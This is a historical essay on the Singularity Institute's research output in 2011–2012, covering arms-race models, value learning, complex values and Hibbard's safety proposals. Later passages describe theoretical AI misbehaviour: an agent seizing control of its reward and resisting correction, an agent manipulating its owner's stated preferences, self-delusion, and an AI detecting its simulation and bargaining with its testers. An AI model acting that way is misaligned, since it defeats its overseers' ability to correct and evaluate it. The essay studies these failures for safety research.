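Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Armstrong and his coauthors recommended building trust between teams, encouraging them to merge, and steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

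The advice about trust and mergers seems sound, but the finding about ignorance is hard to apply. They argued that AI researchers were in practice ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That ignorance would lessen as the teams got closer to building AI, when their choices about safety would matter most. They also noted that secrecy can hinder trust. If teams need to see each other's work before they will agree to slow down, openness might reduce the danger in a way the model leaves out.

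The mathematics is simple, and anyone who knows some game theory can check it. Of SI's other work in this period, only the halting-oracle post was similarly easy to check.

### "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011) surveyed the subject for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, starting with problems that did not depend on any forecast. In one example, a bank uses a machine-learning program to assess mortgage applications. The program is not given the applicants' race, yet it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the program is a neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it uses a more transparent method, an auditor might discover that it relies on applicants' old addresses in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted programs that take over social roles to be open to inspection,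 predictable, and hard to manipulate, and they wanted a person to take responsibility when the programs fail.

General AI would be harder to make safe. The designer of a toaster can imagine what will happen inside it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played better than its programmers, so they could not have predicted its moves. They could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. The designers of a general AI would have to give a similar assurance that it would be safe in situations nobody had imagined. They could not check every possible action, so they would need to check what the system was trying to do.

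The middle of the chapter is about how people should treat machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference whether they are made of silicon or carbon, or whether someone designed them. But some minds might have properties that existing rules do not cover. A copied human brain running a thousand times faster would experience about 17 minutes for every second of outside time. A four-year prison sentence would feel like 4,000 years to it if measured in outside time, but would end in a day and a half if measured in subjective time. They suggested that subjective time is what counts, but did not argue for it. A mind that could copy itself in minutes would also upset the usual arrangement in which people are free to have children and the public supports children whose parents cannot.

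Bostrom and Yudkowsky ended with superintelligence. They imagined that Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. People today would not want to live under it, and future people might feel the same about an AI with today's values. Letting the AI's values change at random would not help, because most random changes would be foolish. The designers would have to build something that could become more ethical than they were, without knowing where they were wrong. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* was an attempt at this problem, but he and Bostrom left it open here.

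LessWrong readers liked the chapter but found little new in it. In the discussion *LINK: Bostrom & Yudkowsky, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"*, one described it as a survey article, and another searched it for the word "friendly" and found nothing. Yudkowsky was evidently willing to do without his own vocabulary for a Cambridge handbook, though that March he had resisted doing so for philosophy journals. A third reader thought the section on unusual minds should have discussed minds that merge, which Sotala and Valpola wrote about soon afterwards.

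The draft is dated 2011, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected the handbook to come out that year, but it took three years longer. The book was out by 19 June 2014, when MIRI published *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and the publisher dates the online edition to 5 July.

### Who got the credit

The collaboration with FHI went beyond these three papers. Armstrong worked with Sotala on a study of past predictions about AI, and Shulman spoke at a conference in Oxford in December 2012. But SI had said in its strategic plan that publishing more would improve its own credibility, and readers of the coauthored papers had little reason to credit SI for them.

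FHI's website lists all three papers as FHI publications: Shulman and Bostrom on evolution, Armstrong and colleagues on arms races, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky on ethics. The version of the evolution paper on Bostrom's website gives that site's address under the authors' names and no affiliation for Shulman. The arms-race report has FHI's name at the top and does not mention SI, though it cites Yudkowsky's work and the chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon. Even on LessWrong, whoever posted *A model of AI development* introduced it as a new report from FHI. Only the ethics chapter clearly credits SI, Yudkowsky's employer. His biography in the draft names SI, and the publisher's record of the final version, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), gives his affiliation under SI's later name.

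SI's supporters, however, counted the papers as SI's work. A LessWrong post, *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, recommended the evolution paper to anyone interested in what SI "has been producing lately". In the November 2011 discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, James Miller, who taught game theory and was writing a book about the singularity, praised Shulman's papers on evolution and arms races as SI work. This was academic approval, and it came before either paper was published. But Miller already knew SI's work well, and Shulman and Bostrom thanked him for comments on the evolution paper, so his praise is weak evidence of what strangers thought.

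A sceptical donor also could not tell how much SI's people had contributed. Shulman is listed first on the evolution paper, which suggests that he did much of the work. But Bostrom had published a book on observation selection effects in 2002, and a reader who knew the field would naturally have seen the paper as a continuation of that book. Karnofsky had wanted evidence that SI's own team had rare ability, and a joint paper with one of the best-known people in the field could not clearly show this.

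Credit mattered less if the aim was to spread the ideas. In April 2011, when Muehlhauser recommended working with established academics, one reader asked whether the two institutes should divide the labour, with only FHI writing for journals. That would have made sense for two organisations with the same concerns, since FHI had Oxford's name. But SI raised its own money and would still have needed something to show its donors.

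## Papers and data the institute paid for

In February 2012, according to MIRI, SI awarded the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write a paper introducing academics to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice. The award was about 4% of what SI had been spending in a year. *The Philosopher's Annual*, which picks the ten best philosophy papers of each year, had chosen two of Briggs's, including one on paradoxes in decision theory.

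The grant fitted a wider change in how SI worked. In the same month, SI announced that contractors and volunteers, mostly remote, would eventually do most of its work (measured in hours) so that core staff could concentrate on what only they could do.

### How the grant worked

Muehlhauser described the procedure on LessWrong in May 2012:

1. SI thinks of a paper that it wants to exist but cannot write itself.
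2. It approaches a few productive academics who would be good at writing it.
3. If one of them agrees, SI awards a grant in return for a certain kind of paper, published in one of a list of journals fixed in advance.
4. SI comments on the outline and the drafts.
5. The author submits the paper, revises it and publishes it.

Briggs's list had ten journals, including *Noûs* and *The Philosophical Review*, two of the most prestigious in philosophy. Muehlhauser did not say whether SI would pay at the start or on publication.

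He named other papers that SI might buy. Martin Peterson could write about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and Thomas Nielsen could develop the idea about learning people's preferences that Muehlhauser and Helm had put in their Springer chapter. Steve Omohundro could improve his argument that advanced AIs will come to behave like the rational agents of economics. Muehlhauser thought the existing argument left much to be desired, although he and Salamon had relied on Omohundro's work in their own chapter. He offered these only as examples and was not sure that any would be a good investment.

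### The argument about the price

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether $20,000 was too much. One thought it was a lot for just a peer-reviewed article, but worth it if SI wanted philosophers to notice its ideas, because a single paper by Briggs would attract more attention than dozens by other people. A consultant calculated that the money would buy about 12 days of work at the rates their employer charged. Another reader pointed out that this came to over $600,000 a year, which no philosopher without tenure could be earning. The consultant replied that it was nearer $387,000 with weekends and holidays off, and that the employer kept much of it.

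Muehlhauser seems to have replied that the paper would take many months, even for someone as skilled as Briggs. The author would have to decide which points to emphasise, then condense about 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would accept.

The most useful comparison was with the American Educational Research Association, which gave up to $20,000 for a one-year project and up to $35,000 for a two-year one. One reader could not believe that anyone could employ an academic for two years on $35,000. Another explained that nobody does, because academics draw a salary for teaching and often combine five or six grants, each covering a bit less than a fifth of their time. SI's grant therefore looks ordinary for a paper that needed many months of part-time work.

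The condition attached to it was less ordinary. The education researchers had only to write an article fit to submit to a journal, whereas Briggs had to get one accepted. A reader warned Muehlhauser that few authors could promise this. Someone answered that a name and a university post good enough to get a paper accepted might be the most valuable thing SI was buying. (Many philosophy journals hide the author's name from reviewers, so Briggs's experience of writing for them probably mattered more.)

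A reader also suggested offering the money as a prize. SI would announce a topic and a sum, and might get several good papers from different fields. The objection was that SI would do better to choose one very good researcher than to depend on people willing to work without guaranteed pay. The reader then proposed an experiment, with $10,000 for a grant and $10,000 for a prize, to see which produced more and better work.

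Others asked what SI would do if Briggs decided that the theory was wrong. One reader thought that outcome would be the best possible use of the money, because it would save SI years of work on a dead end. Muehlhauser took a similar view of criticism in general. He said that SI was still trying to make its ideas precise enough for anyone to attack them properly, and that a critic who managed to do so would have done at least half of SI's work.

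There is no known record that Briggs delivered the paper or that any journal published it. SI may have received a draft without announcing it, but without a published paper the grant could do little for SI's standing among philosophers. Such a paper was still needed in 2018, when a decision theorist posted *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on a paper about a later theory by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The referee published the report partly to explain why their account had "a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy". The referee admired much of Yudkowsky's other writing but had always struggled with his work on decision theory. Briggs might have been able to help with the presentation, but the referee also thought the later theory was mistaken, which no introduction could have fixed.

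### A price list for donors

Muehlhauser's post about the grant was part of *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012), a series in which he proposed projects that donors could pay for and estimated their costs. The other proposals included short primers on important topics, research on strategy, outreach to young mathematicians and building a team to work on Friendly AI. The institute said in its May 2012 report that it was already doing some of these things and would start others if it raised enough money. In July, it referred donors to the series for details of what it might do with more money.

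The series responded to a complaint from Sotala. Muehlhauser had first proposed a scholarly wiki on AI risk, and Sotala replied that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive. Donors had to see the alternatives to judge whether the wiki was the best use of their money. Listing prices helped, but donors also needed some idea of how much good each project would do.

Readers discussed the costs of two projects in detail, and the wiki was the more expensive. One reader took the estimate to include $48,000 for 1,920 hours of staff time, or $25 an hour, and calculated that roughly $18,000 more would go to design and development. This reader thought that was far too much for a simple website. Another said that building the site was the easy part, and that keeping a community active would take many hours every week. Someone who ran a private wiki at FHI said it had not been a great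 success, and suggested a dozen good summary pages instead.

Muehlhauser conceded this might be right, and said three people were already improving LessWrong's existing wiki. By December the Singularity Institute had updated over 120 pages there. It thought its researchers could write shorter papers with this background material available.

In the same discussion, Muehlhauser said that a journal article cost little more than a good wiki article if the author was not choosy about the journal and ignored most of the revisions that did not seem worthwhile. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint in December 2011 about the dozens of hours that authors spend on small changes. It also suggests that being choosy about the journal accounted for much of the $20,000 for Briggs.

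One reader wanted SI to seek large sums from the government. Another doubted that SI's management could usefully spend more than about twice what it already had. Paying outsiders such as Briggs was one way to use extra money without finding more people to manage.

### A collection of past predictions

SI also paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect public predictions about AI, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The search was under way by April 2012, when SI mentioned that remote collaborators were working on it. Wang and Potter found 257 predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI*, a paper for the Beyond AI conference.

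They sorted the predictions into four types. Some gave a date or an outcome, such as Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by 2000 machines would pass his test of human-like conversation 30% of the time. Others were scenarios (if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment) or plans (someone could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it). The rest were claims about the field itself, for example, that nobody could build AI without a new theory of knowledge.

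They also sorted them by method:

- A causal model, which works out what will happen from what is driving it.
- A non-causal model, which continues a trend such as Moore's law without explaining it.
- The outside view, which groups AI with similar cases and assumes that it will follow the same pattern.
- A philosophical argument.
- Expert authority, meaning that the prediction rests on an expert's judgement.
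- Non-expert authority.

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to turn vague claims into ones that evidence could refute. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for instance, had argued that AI was impossible because no machine could recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala extracted a weaker claim, that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI and programmers would have to deal with them. They also found a hidden assumption in his argument, that a real computer program is more like a perfect logician than like a person, who can be inconsistent and still manage.

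Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect poor forecasts even before looking at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI by 2040 may have to wait until 2040 to find out. AI might also depend on new ideas, which are much harder to schedule than routine work. Publishers can roughly predict when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians seldom tried to say when anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was then unsolved. Many forecasters argued that AI would arrive once computers matched some measure of the brain's power. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that this argument works only if no new ideas are needed, which the forecasters often did not show.

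### What the predictions showed

Only 95 of the 257 predictions included an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong used some judgement to reduce each estimate to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later noted that this method might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

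The predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. One, called the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of it. If the law were true, older people should also predict much nearer dates, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

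The other explanation, which fit the data better, is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, soon enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass them. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The pattern was similar among 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala called the figure for experts weak evidence, but concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that everyone should be much less certain about dates. By November 2026 many forecasters expected AI very soon, and the AI Futures Project, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

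Some readers doubted the comparison between experts and non-experts from the beginning. In the LessWrong thread *How We’re Predicting AI*, one thought that expert predictions since the 1970s might be converging on a date around 2050, and that non-experts might be following the experts. A commenter who had evidently worked with the data also remembered that many non-experts based their predictions on what experts said.

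The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether each person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the "expert authority" column, which recorded how each prediction was made. It marked 62 predictions, the same number they had called expert. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and an amateur who relied on experts could count as an expert. Hutter, an AI researcher, was in the non-expert group, while Bostrom, a philosopher, was among the experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

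Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, using AI Impacts' classification. The table shows his results alongside the median dates AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
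| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups look quite different, although the numbers are small. Only 13 of the predictions since 2000 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups. The data don't show whether AGI researchers expected AI sooner because they knew more about it or whether they chose the field because they already thought AI was close. SI's contacts in AI were mostly AGI researchers, so it had reason to be careful about relying on their predicted dates.

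Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the broader conclusion still held, because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had still failed, and the psychological evidence had not changed. Sotala is partly right, since if experts' predictions are fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong. But this doesn't show that experts know no more than other people, and without the comparison between the two groups, Armstrong and Sotala had little direct evidence for that claim. A note now attached to SI's December 2012 newsletter is harsher than Sotala. It describes the paper's findings as "based on a dataset error", although only one of them was.

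The collection stayed useful longer than the comparison did. Grace found the mistake only because SI's data were public, and AI Impacts kept using the data. It removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that were not about general AI, and added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, which left 65 entries. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. AI Impacts also found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them. SI received clearer credit for this work than for the papers with Bostrom, because AI Impacts named the collection after SI.

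### A survey of proposed solutions

In the discussion of the wiki, a reader urged SI to help make AI risk a proper academic discipline. Muehlhauser replied that he was working with Sotala and Yampolskiy on a paper that would give the field some "form" by summarising the problem and the proposed responses. That paper, already in progress in May 2012, became "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk".

It covers proposals of three kinds:

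- **What society could do.** The boards that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted to vet AI projects would come under this heading.
- **External constraints on an AGI's behaviour.** Confining an AI and controlling what it can communicate is an example.
- **Internal design.** These proposals aim at an AGI that is safe because of how it is built, as SI hoped a Friendly AI would be.

The survey is long, with more than 150 references. It made up for a weakness in SI's earlier work, because Muehlhauser and Salamon's Springer chapter had dealt only briefly with alternatives to Friendly AI. Readers who doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI could now find the other options in one place. Sotala and Yampolskiy began cautiously, noting that many researchers expected AGI within 20 to 100 years. After the study of predictions, Sotala had good reason to prefer such a wide range.

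SI supported the survey mainly with its staff's time. Muehlhauser worked on the early version but did not co-author the published one, and Sotala was on the staff by the end of 2012. The survey came out in 2015 in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, three years after Muehlhauser had listed it among SI's papers in development. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Corrigendum* (2015), a correction to the article, followed on 21 May.

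## Papers at the AGI conferences and Winter Intelligence, 2011–2012

Most of the books and journals SI's people wrote for had more philosophers than programmers among their readers. The people trying to build AGI had their own conference, held every year since 2008. Its organisers said that AI began as an attempt to make thinking machines, but that most researchers had since turned to "narrow AI", systems for one tightly limited kind of task. In *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, they called theirs the only major conference series devoted wholly to the original goal. Google hosted the fourth meeting, AGI-11, in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011.

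Authors could submit a ten-page paper or a three-page position statement. Anonymous reviewers assessed the submissions, and the programme committee decided which authors would give talks and which would show posters. AGI-11 reported accepting 27% of submissions as full papers, or 52% including posters. The proceedings, Schmidhuber, Thorisson and Looks (2011), *Artificial General Intelligence*, match these figures, with 28 full and 26 short papers from 103 submissions. The main AI conferences usually accepted about a quarter of submissions, so AGI-11 was easier to get into, especially with a short paper.

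The series was outside the mainstream by its organisers' account, but it attracted some well-known researchers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, edited the 2011 proceedings. The 2012 programme committee included Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI; Rich Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; and Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

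### What SI wanted from AGI-11

SI had reason to talk to AGI developers because it feared the mistakes they might make. Tallinn told Karnofsky in their call that the developers he had spoken to did not necessarily know about the problem of Friendly AI. SI also hoped to recruit. According to Karnofsky's February 2011 notes, Yudkowsky would attend to make the connections he needed for a future Friendly AI team. Peter de Blanc was trying to get one or two papers accepted, and Steve Rayhawk was writing a position paper, both partly to raise SI's prestige.

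Murray later corrected the notes to say that de Blanc and Rayhawk were both working on demonstrations for the conference and that de Blanc had submitted a paper. Neither name is on the list of accepted papers. The reviewers probably rejected de Blanc's paper, unless he withdrew it, and Rayhawk may never have finished his.

Yudkowsky and Daniel Dewey, the research associate, each had a paper in the proceedings of the 2011 AGI conference. dblp's index of the proceedings, *AGI 2011*, lists both as short papers of six pages each.

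### Dewey on learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, asked what would happen if someone made an extremely intelligent agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in whatever way brings it the most reward. AIXI is the idealised version of such an agent. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. Consider every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and discard those that contradict its experience so far.
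2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, so simple explanations dominate.
3. Use the weighted programs to predict what would follow from each action, and take the action with the highest expected total reward.

No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. AIXI is useful for showing what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do if its goal were reward.

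AIXI receives its reward as a number, along with everything else it observes. Its designers may send a high number when it cures a disease, but AIXI acts to maximize the number itself. An agent that understood its situation well enough would see that it could take over the source of the numbers.

Suppose an agent can receive a reward of at most 1 per step, will run for a million steps, and earns 0.9 per step from honest work, for a total of 900,000. If it could seize control of its reward in 1,000 steps and receive 1 per step from then on, it would earn 999,000. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from taking control back. The designers could threaten to punish it with a low reward, but they could not do so once it controlled the reward. The threat would work only while the agent thought its attempt might fail. If failure meant earning nothing, it would wait until it was about 90%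 sure of success.

Dewey concluded that in the real world reinforcement learning can only produce agents that maximise expected reward. People want other things, so such agents would often work against them.

One way out is to give the agent a utility function that scores what happens in the world instead of adding up rewards. But then the designers have to write down the right function at the start. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, begins with many possible utility functions and treats the question of which is right as something to find out. The two kinds of agent calculate the value of an action *a* as follows:

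- **AIXI:** Σₕ P(h | a) × R(h)
- **Value learner:** Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, past and future. P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*, given its experience so far, and R(h) is the total reward in it. The value learner replaces R(h) with a weighted average of the scores that the possible utility functions U give the history. The weight on each score is P(U | h), the probability that U is the right function given that history.

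For instance, a household robot might be unsure whether its owner wants tea or coffee, and assign tea a probability of 60%. One utility function gives 1 for serving tea, the other gives 1 for serving coffee, and both give 0 for anything else. The coffee machine works only half the time.

| Plan | Score if the owner wants tea (60%) | Score if the owner wants coffee (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
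| Make tea at once | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Make coffee at once | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ask, then make what the owner wants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Dewey's idea is attractive because the robot asks about its owner's wishes without anyone having to program it to be curious about them. It asks because finding out raises the expected value of what it does next.

The difficulty is that the designers have to supply P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence. Tea is easier to make, so the robot could badger its owner into asking for it. If the rule treats any request for tea as proof that the owner wants it, badgering is worth 1, and the robot will prefer it to asking honestly. If the rule gives a badgered answer no weight, the probability stays at 60%, and badgering is worth only 0.6. Value learning therefore requires designers to specify how to recognise human values instead of specifying the values themselves.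 This may well be an easier problem, but Dewey did not solve it.

Stuart Armstrong later studied this kind of manipulation in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). He pointed out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values, which may give it a reason to interfere with the learning. He found a complete solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, as Dewey's do, but warned that its conditions might be too restrictive for agents in general.

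The formula also needs a common scale. If the coffee function gave 10 instead of 1, making coffee at once would be worth 2, more than making tea at once, even though the owner probably still wants tea. The evidence about the owner doesn't determine which scale is right.

Dewey had a draft out by April 2011, and Curt Welch criticised it harshly in an online discussion with Tim Tyler (Welch and Tyler, 2011). Welch complained that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement learning without using the term or citing the field. Tyler replied that AIXI is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning agent. Welch accepted that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would "wirehead", or stimulate its own reward directly, but thought any agent actually built would have the same weakness.

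Welch's first complaint no longer applies to the published version, in which Dewey discusses reinforcement learning from the abstract onwards. Either the reviewers or readers like Welch may have prompted the change. The other complaint is only partly right. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that a value learner updates its utility function by an abstract rule, not by reading a physical signal that it could tamper with. The learner would use its current rule to judge any plan to alter that rule, and would usually reject the plan. But a real machine would have to store an approximation of the rule, and Dewey's formula doesn't guarantee that the approximation would behave as well as the original.

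### Yudkowsky on complex values

Dewey assumed that designers could not simply write down what people want. Yudkowsky (2011) argued for that assumption in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. (This paper is a much shorter version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the title under which SI counted it.) He was answering two common reactions to the problem of Friendly AI. Some people proposed a simple goal they thought would be enough, while others said that constraining an AI was unnecessary or wrong.

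Yudkowsky took his example of a simple goal from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers could then make human happiness the basic drive of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine with this drive might fill space with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that a machine that intelligent would not mistake a picture for a person.

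Yudkowsky replied that the machine need not be making a mistake. Any set of examples of happy people fits many goals, only one of which the designers intended. The machine would pursue whichever goal it had acquired, even if it understood that its designers had meant something else.

Yudkowsky also drew on the philosopher William Frankena, who had listed many things that people seem to value for their own sake, such as health, knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and novelty. He argued that these do not reduce to one another, and that leaving out even one could ruin the result. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* describes a future that keeps every human value except novelty, in which people might relive a single perfect experience for ever.

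Careful wording would not solve the problem. *Value is complex and fragile* reproduces an example of Yudkowsky's in which someone has a device that brings about any outcome they describe, and wants to use it to get their mother out of a burning building. The device might deliver her body without her head. The wisher could rule that out, but would then have to decide whether a frozen head counts as a person, and settle every other case that nobody had thought of. A safe wish would have to include everything the wisher cares about.

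People who did not want to constrain an AI often thought it parochial to impose human values on the future. Yudkowsky answered that an unconstrained AI would not produce a rich and varied universe. With most possible goals, an AI would not value variety and would fill the universe with copies of whatever it wanted. He concluded that Friendly AI was possible but not simple, and that an AI should learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for further reflection.

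In the LessWrong thread *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one commenter said that the site's readers had seen most of this before, but thought it useful to have it all in one place. Another argued that an AI would not need to value novelty for its own sake, because any efficient searcher avoids repeating itself while there is still something to explore, and exploring a galaxy would take a very long time. This is a fair point about the early stages, but such an AI would explore only to find the best thing to do, and once it had found that, it would have no further reason to vary what it did.

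A third reader quoted another blog's complaint that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since nobody still believed that a trivial goal would be enough, and even Hibbard had meant something more complex. The complaint misses Yudkowsky's main point, that people hide the complexity inside ordinary words such as "happy" and then think they have specified something simple. A contributor to a later discussion, also called *Complexity of value*, explained why more training might not help. An AI that learns to find the truth about many subjects will probably be good at finding it about new ones, because finding the truth has a common core. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in three situations may still behave badly in a fourth.

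The two AGI-11 papers are more convincing together than separately. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would have to learn human values, and Dewey gave a mathematical description of an agent that would learn them.

### Two meetings called Winter Intelligence

FHI used the name Winter Intelligence for two events in Oxford. The first was a conference in January 2011, seven months before AGI-11. Yudkowsky presented his argument about complex values at the January conference, according to a commenter in the LessWrong thread on his paper.

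The second event was a pair of conferences that FHI hosted at St Anne's College from 8 to 11 December 2012. AGI-12, the next in the annual series after AGI-11, dealt with how to build AGI. AGI Impacts was the first conference on the safety and effects of AGI, and it also covered which research to encourage or avoid. The Singularity Institute called AGI Impacts a special track of AGI-12, but the editors of the AGI-12 proceedings treated it as a separate conference and did not print its papers.

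In *Artificial General Intelligence*, editors Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) report that AGI-12 accepted 34 of 80 submissions and required every paper to contribute in some way to the development of AGI. Safety papers could qualify by proposing a design or theory, as the three papers connected to SI did. SI had some influence over the selection because Louie Helm was on the programme committee, but he was one of about 40 members, and there is no record of which papers he reviewed.

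### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Hibbard, who wrote two of the three papers, had been criticising SI for years. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writing, includes a 2003 critique of SI's guidelines on Friendly AI and a 2005 critique of its collective volition theory. In July 2012 he published a dialogue with Muehlhauser about the dangers of AI. In September he posted his two AGI-12 papers and a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", about the article that Yudkowsky had attacked.

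The first, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", starts from a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. AIXI averages over infinitely many programs, but Hibbard's agent looks for the single most probable one among programs that use limited memory and may involve chance. He gave a program of *n* bits a prior weight of 4⁻ⁿ and multiplied this by the probability that the program would produce what the agent has observed.

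Hibbard proved that the search always ends. A program that just lists the observations in a table always fits them perfectly. If the table takes *n* bits, its score is 4⁻ⁿ. Any longer program has a smaller prior weight and can't fit better, so it scores less. The agent therefore has to check only programs of up to *n* bits. The method is still impractical, because even a table of 1,000 bits would mean checking more than 10³⁰¹ programs.

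He then took up three ways in which an agent might do things its designers did not intend.

**Self-delusion.** Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued at AGI-11 that a reinforcement learner would alter its own observations if it could. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing a clean room, for example, might hold a photograph of one in front of its camera. Hibbard proposed defining the utility function by the agent's model of the world, so that the robot's utility would depend on whether the room was clean according to everything it knew. Blocking the camera would then only make the robot less certain. He noted that this would not hold for an agent with a perfect model of a completely predictable world, which would gain nothing by continuing to look.

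Omohundro and Bostrom had described drives to seek resources and survival. Hibbard preferred to call these "unintended instrumental actions", because an agent's utility function contains its entire motivation. If the value of that function falls whenever people's health or well-being falls, the agent has no separate drive that could lead it to take what people need. This is correct, but it protects people only if the agent has the right utility function.

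Hibbard accepted Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence that people cannot accurately describe their own values. He suggested that a program might learn those values from data, as in machine translation, where programs that learned from large amounts of real text had done better than rules written by linguists. But this would take a very powerful AI, which would not be safe until it had learned people's values.

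His solution was to use two agents. The first does nothing but observe people and objects for a set period and then report the most probable model of the world, including a model of each person's values. Hibbard argued that it would have no reason to distort its report, because the history it is trying to explain is already over and it does not predict the effects of its report.

The first agent still needs to observe actions to learn how the world responds to them. Hibbard gave the job of acting to many separate human-level AIs, which would talk to people on the first agent's behalf. He described these AIs as safe but did not explain how to make them safe, a large gap in a paper about AI safety. His proof covers only the mathematical definition of the first agent, not an attempt to implement it on a real computer.

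The second agent acts. To judge each possible future, it in effect shows that future to a simulated copy of every living person, who explores it briefly and scores it from 0 to 1. The agent then combines the scores, giving extra credit for raising low ones. Limiting everyone to the same range is a rough answer to the problem of scale in Dewey's formula.

Hibbard blocked two ways the agent could cheat. It might change people to make them easier to please, as the genie in Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter did by rewiring everyone's brains, so the scores are based on the values people held when the agent started, not on their future values. The agent might also create new people who were easy to please, so only people alive at the start give scores.

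These rules would eventually leave the world under the values of an earlier generation, a problem Bostrom and Yudkowsky had illustrated by imagining an AI built by Archimedes. Hibbard suggested relearning people's values from time to time, but acknowledged that letting the utility function change might bring new risks.

Hibbard admitted that he could not prove the second agent safe, but he claimed that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest possible score. This holds only if the simulated people understand what they are looking at. The agent would search an enormous number of futures for the ones that score best on a short visit, and some of these might look much better than they are. Hibbard touched on this when he listed the problem that his simulated people would be picturing the future instead of living in it.

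### Testing an AI in a simulation

Hibbard's other paper, "Decision Support for Safe AI Design", also relies on the agent that only learns. Designers would use the agent's model of the world to simulate a proposed AI many times before building it. They would then explore the results on a screen that combined features of Google Earth with Vis5D, a program for displaying weather forecasts that Hibbard had helped to write. Even if the simulations predicted the future inaccurately, they would show what the AI expected to achieve by following its goal, and a designer might notice that the plan included something terrible.

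The AI might work out that it was in a simulation and try to influence the people watching. Hibbard imagined it writing a message into the simulated world that offered to work for them in the real one in return for a higher score. He suggested three precautions:

- The AI's utility function refers only to the simulated world.
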